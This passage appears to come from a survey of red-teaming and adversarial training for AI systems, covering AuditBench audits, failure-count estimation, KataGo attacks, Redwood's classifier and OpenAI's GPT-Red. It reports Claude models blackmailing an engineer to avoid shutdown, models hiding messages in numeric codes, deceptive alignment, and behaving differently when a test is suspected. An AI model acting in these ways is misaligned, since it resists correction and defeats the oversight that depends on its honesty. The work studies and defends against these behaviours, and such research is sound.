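One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, since an investigator would have to think of claiming to work at Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's messages itself, it invented users who worked there. The investigator followed up on this and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

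In other cases, the tools found the evidence but the investigator did not understand it. One model responded to impossible programming problems with code that only returned the answers to the known test cases. An interpretability tool picked out features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

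Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tester who had tried the tools only on the easiest type would have greatly overestimated how well they work.

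The formula from the start of this section gives a rough idea of how informative such results are. The table shows the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like the planted ones after a search finds nothing, assuming the chance was 50% before the search.

| Search | Measured power | Chance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, one run | 13% | 47% |
| Anthropic's investigators, pooled | 42% | 37% |
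| AuditBench, hardest models, average tool | 22% | 44% |
| AuditBench, all models, best tool | 58% | 30% |
| Anthropic's agent with parallel conversations | 70% | 23% |

These figures assume no false alarms, which is generous to an investigator with ten guesses. They also assume that real hidden behaviours are about as hard to find as planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small part of the network in a recognisable way, so behaviours that develop gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find. This conflicts with the argument that natural failures are easier to find than planted ones. Cryptographic backdoors are probably harder to find than natural failures, but behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier.

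### Estimating how many failure modes remain

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many animals live in a forest after catching only some of them. Their methods use the overlap between catches. Suppose one search finds 30 failure modes and a second, independent search finds 20, with 12 in common. The second search found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the failure modes, then its 20 are 40% of the total, which must be

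30 × 20 / 12 = 50.

Together the searches found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different failure modes, so about 12 remain unseen.

The estimate is too low if the searches share blind spots. Suppose the policy has 100 failure modes, but neither search can reach 50 of them because both use the same judge. Among the 50 they can reach, the first finds 60% and the second 40%. The counts are again 30, 20 and 12, so the estimate is again 50, and we can't tell from the counts that another 50 exist.

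Searches that specialise in different failures cause the opposite error, because their small overlap makes the total look larger than it is. AuditBench has an example. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the investigator identified models that defer to users who are wrong, compared with 17 runs with ordinary chat. For models that withhold information out of concern for animals, the summaries lowered the count from 60 to 37.

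A single search can also provide an estimate if the tester records how often each failure mode appears. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applies this idea to fuzzing, a way of testing software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The approach treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and each input as a catch. If n inputs have revealed f₁ species exactly once each, the chance that the next input reveals a new species is about

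f₁ / n.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new failure mode is f₁ / n, where n is the number of runs so far and f₁ is the number of failure modes that appeared exactly once. Suppose 10,000 runs of a policy have produced 38 failure modes, six of which appeared only once. The chance is then about 6 in 10,000, so the tester should expect to wait roughly 1,700 runs for a new one. A related formula estimates that at least f₁² / (2f₂) failure modes remain unseen, where f₂ is the number that appeared exactly twice. If f₂ is three, the formula gives at least six.

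If many failure modes have appeared only once, there are probably many more that the search has just missed. Estimating their number this way requires runs drawn independently from one distribution, but most searches for failures learn from each result. A search that keeps returning to the same few prompts will see each failure many times, so f₁, the number of failure modes seen only once, will be small and the search will look complete. Someone also has to decide which failures count as the same mode, which is fairly easy for crashes in a program and much harder for a chatbot's replies.

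Even when the estimates are accurate, finding the remaining failures may take far too long. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took about twice as many machines. Each fixed number of additional bugs found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines, so the number needed grew exponentially.

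Suppose a policy has one failure mode that appears once in 100 runs, another that appears once in 1,000, another once in 10,000, and so on. A tester will probably find the first within 100 runs, and each later one takes about ten times as many runs as the one before. If finding the first three takes a day, finding the fourth would take about ten days, and the fifth more than three months.

Finding the next failure takes this much effort if we continue the same kind of search. A different kind may find it quickly, as happened with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, but the record of the first search doesn't show which other kind to try.

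### Failures outside the searcher's reach

A search cannot find a failure that the judge has no rule for. One AuditBench model hides messages about the welfare of AI systems by writing them as numerical codes for letters, but only when its task appears to be writing training data for other models. A judge that checks for insults or dangerous instructions might not flag the numbers. To find this behaviour, the search would have to include that kind of task, and the judge would have to decode the numbers. Petri's standard instructions also covered only part of what might go wrong, because they concentrated on high-stakes situations such as opportunities for sabotage.

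A broader judge that flags anything odd would catch more failures, but it would also raise more false alarms for people to read. Anthropic's agent with parallel conversations already has this problem.

Long interactions are hard to search because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If a searcher has ten sensible choices at each of 20 turns, the conversation can go 10²⁰ ways. An opponent can sometimes search long interactions by learning from a score along the way. The opponent that beat KataGo did this in games where the decisive capture came after more than a hundred moves. The searcher has no such guidance when the early turns show no sign of the later failure. Each attempt also takes longer. If an AI agent fails only after a week of work, 1,000 attempts take 1,000 agent-weeks of computing.

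A target may also act differently when it detects signs of a test. The most worrying form is deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates when it sees cues that it is in training and stops when they are missing. Christiano and colleagues treat this as a kind of backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by the absence of those cues. A search limited to scenarios that look like tests would never trigger it.

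Recent models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. If it considered the possibility equally often in real use, the tests could still be representative.

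Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves once in 1,000 runs when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the tester will see the failure only once in 25,000 runs. The tester would need about 75,000 runs, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the model never suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there is 25 times the measured one.

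A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes improvements harder to interpret. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the Institute replayed a scenario in which an earlier Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone cannot show whether the newer models are safer or hold back when they suspect a test.

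The obvious experiment is to run the same scenario with and without signs of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that this comparison can mislead if the tester first adjusted one version until the model misbehaved. The tester will have selected that version partly for chance results and for details that happen to suit it, so almost any later change will seem to reduce the misbehaviour, whether or not it removes the real cause. To limit this effect, they tried out their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions. Their main study then varied 12 conditions independently, including whether people would review the model's actions, over more than 600,000 runs.

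Wu and Hilton suggest that a tester define a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives at least some probability to anything the model might meet in use, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action under it. The tester would not need to build a convincing scenario. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a model could not meet it by accident, or harmless mistakes would make up most of the estimate. This is still only a proposal, since Wu and Hilton tested their own methods on single tokens from small models.

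## Does training on the found failures remove the weakness?

Developers usually respond to a search's findings by training the policy on them. This tends to stop the policy from failing on those inputs and on close variants, but it often leaves the underlying weakness in place. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the Go program KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair. The final version beat all the opponents it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation, then won 81% of games against it when it used 512 visits per move. (More visits mean more search.)

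### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a policy to do well on average. Adversarial training adjusts it to do better on the inputs where it currently does worst. If θ stands for the policy's weights, and F(x, θ) is the probability that it fails on input x, the goal is

minimise over θ [ the maximum of F(x, θ) over all x in X ].

The inner maximisation is the search for a failure, with θ fixed. The outer minimisation is the repair. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) gives the standard version for classifiers, where the searcher may change each training input x_i only slightly. The searcher finds the changed input x†_i with the highest loss, and the training program then moves the weights a small step against the gradient of that loss, averaged over a batch B:

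θ_new = θ − λ · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ; x†_i, y_i),

where y_i is the correct label and λ sets the size of the step.

The worst input depends on θ, so each training step can make the last search out of date. For small image classifiers, a search may take only a few gradient calculations, so the program can repeat it before each step. For a Go program, the search involves training an opponent, which can take hundreds of days on a graphics processor. Developers can therefore run only a few searches, and they train for a long time on the results of each.

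Training for too long on one finding can make a policy worse. The rock-paper-scissors policy described earlier plays rock half the time, so a search returns an opponent that always plays paper and gains a quarter of a point per round. A policy trained only against that opponent would learn the best reply, which is to always play scissors. It would win every round of a retest against the paper player but lose every round to an opponent that always plays rock. Its exploitability would rise from a quarter of a point to a full point per round.

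Mixing in ordinary examples prevents such extreme results, but the repaired policy is a new target and needs a new search. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this with a neural network that decodes error signals from a quantum computer. A searcher fooled the original network in 91.2% of attempts. After adversarial training, the same searcher succeeded in only 16.2%, while the network's accuracy on ordinary data fell from about 96% to 94.5%. Successful attacks at the original weak point fell by 96%, but a new searcher trained from scratch found a different one.

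### Redwood Research's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt by the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research to make one kind of failure extremely rare through adversarial training. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, was meant to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. The classifier was the target, and a failure was an injury that it let through.

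People did most of the searching because no program could reliably judge whether a sentence described an injury. In the first round, paid contractors wrote stories on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a story containing an injury if the classifier put the chance of one below 5%. In the second round, OpenAI's GPT-3 paraphrased these stories, which added about 12,500 examples to the training data.

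For the third round, the researchers gave the contractors a tool that did part of the optimisation. It used gradients to highlight the words that most affected the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the score most. The contractor chose among them and made sure the story still contained an injury.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
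|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after training, but the failure rate on ordinary text did not change. That rate was already very low because the researchers had set the classifier to block anything with more than about a 0.2% chance of describing an injury, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. The test used about 100,000 labelled continuations, of which 2,447 described injuries. The classifier missed two of these before training and two after, so the test could not have detected even a halving of the failure rate.

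The team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first public account had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of describing an injury.

The team gave several possible reasons for the result. Contractors were told to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly submitted borderline cases, and the classifier saw few blatant ones that could fool it. Many contractors also reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The researchers came to suspect that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. They did not conclude that adversarial training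 cannot work, because a larger model and more frequent retraining might have done better.

### Three defences for a Go program

KataGo is a more favourable test. Tseng and colleagues point out that it plays far better than any person, that its opponent can only make legal moves, and that in a zero-sum game resisting attacks need not conflict with playing well. KataGo also had a specific weakness to remove, its vulnerability to the cyclic attack, in which an opponent lures it into building a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

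The researchers tested three defences by training new adversarial policies against each. The policies used 600 visits per move throughout. The table gives their win rates, the number of visits the defended program used, and their training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | Adversarial policy | Program's visits per move | Policy's win rate | Policy's share of computation |
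|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round policy | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round policy | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
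| After nine rounds | First new policy | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | First new policy | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second new policy | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Second new policy | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

#### Hand-made positions

The first defence came from KataGo's developers, who in December 2022 began starting some of its training games from hand-made positions containing rings. The share of such games grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as players found more kinds of ring. In December 2023, after a year of this training, KataGo still lost 65% of games to a new cyclic policy when playing at 4,096 visits.

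Another policy found a weakness, unrelated to rings, in how KataGo handles Go's superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. The policy set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then needed to capture one back, but superko made the recapture illegal. Without the recapture, a dead group of the policy's stones came back to life. KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but superko rarely affects the best move in ordinary games, which may be why training had not taught the network to take it into account here.

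In February 2024, the developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May, the cyclic policy's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift policy lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another policy, which built a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. They started from an earlier cyclic policy and trained it for the equivalent of 293 days on one graphics processor.

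#### Nine rounds of attack and repair

For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo and training the adversarial policy. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversarial policy and the rest against itself. The adversarial policy then trained against a frozen copy of the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversarial policy at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents play badly by normal standards.

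The researchers also trained two new policies that had no access to the intermediate versions of KataGo. Both beat the final version easily at 512 visits but almost never won at 4,096. The 5% figure for the first new policy is its training compute as a share of the total used to train the defended program, including the policies trained along the way to attack it.

The adversarial policies from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against KataGo at 16 visits or more, but the ninth-round policy beat those same versions of KataGo even when they used many visits. The earlier policies had probably become stuck refining a poor strategy. A developer who had stopped after round eight would have wrongly concluded that the repairs had made KataGo robust.

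#### A different architecture

The third defence was the program described earlier that uses a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. The original adversarial policy won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without retraining. After further training, the policy won 78% at 65,536 visits. The policy's share of computation is above 100% because the transformer program had trained for only 563 days on one graphics processor, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo. The policy's further training alone took about 410 days on the same measure.

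Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and had the original adversarial policy play each one 30 times. It won 70.4% of games against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also better at judging which rings would survive. Architecture can therefore make a known attack less effective. But every repaired version of KataGo also did well against old opponents, and Ju and colleagues leave the design of new attacks to future work, so the mixed network may still be vulnerable to them.

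### Why the new attacks resembled the old one

The policies from all nine rounds attacked rings, and so did both new ones. The rings differed in size, position, surrounding stones and especially the shape of the small group inside. One policy built a ring that depended on several loose connections, then threatened to cut one of them. KataGo defended the connection, filled its own last liberty, and lost the whole ring.

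A person who understands one of these attacks can stop nearly all of them, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring itself. But KataGo seems to learn each variation more or less separately. If rings differed in only ten ways, each with two possibilities, there would be 1,024 kinds of ring, and a round of training would cover a small part of them.

The starting points of the searches could also explain the similarity, because in the nine rounds each policy began as a copy of the one before. But the first new policy began from an early version of the original that had not yet discovered rings, and it still learned to attack them. The gift policy started from that same version and found a different weakness. So rings were probably still among the easiest weaknesses to find, even after nine rounds of training against them.

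The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Before any repairs, the original policy beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, while the two new policies won 4% and 5% at that setting against the version with nine rounds of training. Attackers now have to find more specialised strategies. Extra search is an effective defence against some of these but not all, since the ninth-round policy won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

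It is hard to say how much more training the new policies would have needed. Both had stopped improving by the end, but the original policy had also made little progress for a few hundred days of computing before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

The repairs also reduced KataGo's strength in ordinary play. When both used 4,096 visits, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had been through nine rounds.

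### Making the search cheaper

Across the nine rounds, training the adversarial policies took 5,114 GPU-days and repairing KataGo took 282, so finding attacks took about 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust, but that someone would first have to find a faster way to produce them.

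One method they suggest, though they did not test it, is latent adversarial training. Instead of looking for an input that makes the policy fail, the searcher changes the activations inside the network. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer, and let g be the rest of the network. Training then aims to

minimise over θ the average over x of [ the maximum of L( g(h(x) + δ), y ) over all δ of size at most ε ].

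Gradients can guide this search directly because activations, unlike Go moves or words, can change by tiny amounts. The searcher also doesn't need to know which input triggers the failure. If a chatbot misbehaves after a secret phrase, changing its activations may produce the same misbehaviour without the phrase, and training can then discourage it.

The limit ε is hard to choose. If it is too small, the search may never reach the internal states that cause real failures. If it is too large, the policy trains on states that no input could produce, and its ordinary performance may suffer. A policy that withstands every change up to size ε at one layer may still fail on a real input that changes the activations by more than ε.

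### Training an attacker and a defender together

Another way to run more searches is to train one language model to attack and another to defend, so that each keeps learning as the other improves. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained models this way and then attacked them with methods that adapt to each target. The table gives the attacks' success rates against versions of a Qwen model. Self-RedTeam is an earlier self-play method.

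| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (readable prompts) | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP (readable prompts) | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| Greedy Coordinate Gradient | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| The new method's own attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

The new method's training did not use the first three attacks, so these figures are better evidence than a retest with the attacker from the game. The improvement was greatest for readable prompts, which the defence was mainly designed to stop. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which often produces gibberish, still succeeded against the new method about a quarter of the time, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam.

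*RvB* (2026) reports a similar contest between an attacker and a guardrail that tries to block its attacks. After four rounds, the guardrail stopped 45% of the attacker's latest attempts, up from none at the start, but more than half still succeeded. Successful attacks took an average of 11.1 conversation turns, up from 1.5. The guardrail also got better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds, as KataGo did.

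The largest such effort is OpenAI's, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI trained its attacker, also called GPT-Red, against many defenders that were learning at the same time. In each round, the training program picks a task, such as a web search, and one place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, such as a single search result. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender and submits the best one. The program rejects any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering a file that an outsider could not reach.

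The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the planted instructions. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and finishes its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing everything. Training against many defenders helps GPT-Red look for each model's weaknesses and keeps it from specialising in one model. But it does not guarantee varied attacks, since searchers can lose variety even when their targets keep changing.

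OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report that self-play made defenders more robust on tests not used in training, and that GPT-5.6 is the company's most robust model against prompt injection so far. But they write that robustness "remains far from solved". They used a learning attacker partly because models trained on fixed collections of attacks quickly overfit to the patterns in them.

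OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to evaluate its models. If a model was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisting GPT-Red is weaker evidence of robustness than resisting a searcher that wasn't used in the training. In October 2025, researchers showed that attacks adapted to each defence could defeat 12 published defences that had seemed strong.

### When training improves only the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of a narrow repair. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests.

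| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI also reasoning about its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On this measure, the last two datasets look equally good. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a much wider range of situations. The model trained to give advice misbehaved least overall in an older version of those audits, even though it was trained on less than a twentieth as much data. In its training examples, the user faced the dilemma, so the model could not do well on the tests just by recognising a familiar kind of scenario.

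The same pattern appeared in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases similar to the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They consider such training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything that needs fixing, but the blackmail test was a sign of a broader problem.

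Goodhart's law applies to the red team's own findings. Before the repair, the failure rate on the inputs the team found is evidence of a weakness. Once developers train on those inputs, the rate can fall even if the weakness largely remains. This is the causal Goodhart effect introduced earlier. It hardly arises while the policy is frozen, but it becomes a serious problem when developers start to change the policy.

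Suppose a weakness has 1,000 variations and a search finds 50 of them. One kind of training teaches the policy to handle only those 50, while another removes the weakness completely. Both reduce the failure rate on the 50 known variations to zero, but the first leaves the other 950 in place.

### Keeping some searches out of training

A developer can tell the two kinds of training apart by holding back some of the findings from training. If the policy trains on 20 of the 50 and then also handles the other 30, it has probably learned something general. A policy that still failed on a tenth of the variations would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time, assuming the 30 are a random sample of them.

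Failures held back from a search are usually a poor test of whether training on the rest removed the weakness, because one searcher tends to find similar failures. In Redwood's project, a classifier that had learned to recognise the contractors' style would have done well on held-back examples from the same contractors. It is safer to keep the results of a whole search out of training, and to give that search its own method and starting point. Tseng and colleagues did this when they trained new policies without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, and Anthropic's separate audits served the same purpose.

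Held-out searches also lose their value if developers consult them too often. Suppose a team tries 20 training recipes, each of which leaves 20% of the variations unfixed, and tests them all on the same 30 held-out failures. On average, a recipe will fail six of the 30 tests. The best-looking one will typically fail only two or three by chance, and the team will think it has cut the weakness by more than half. On 30 new held-out failures, the same recipe would fail six tests on average.

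A developer can't responsibly hold a dangerous failure back from training, and so leave it in a product, just to have something to measure. It can instead train on that failure and then search the repaired policy again. For Go programs, the second search has taken far more resources than the training.
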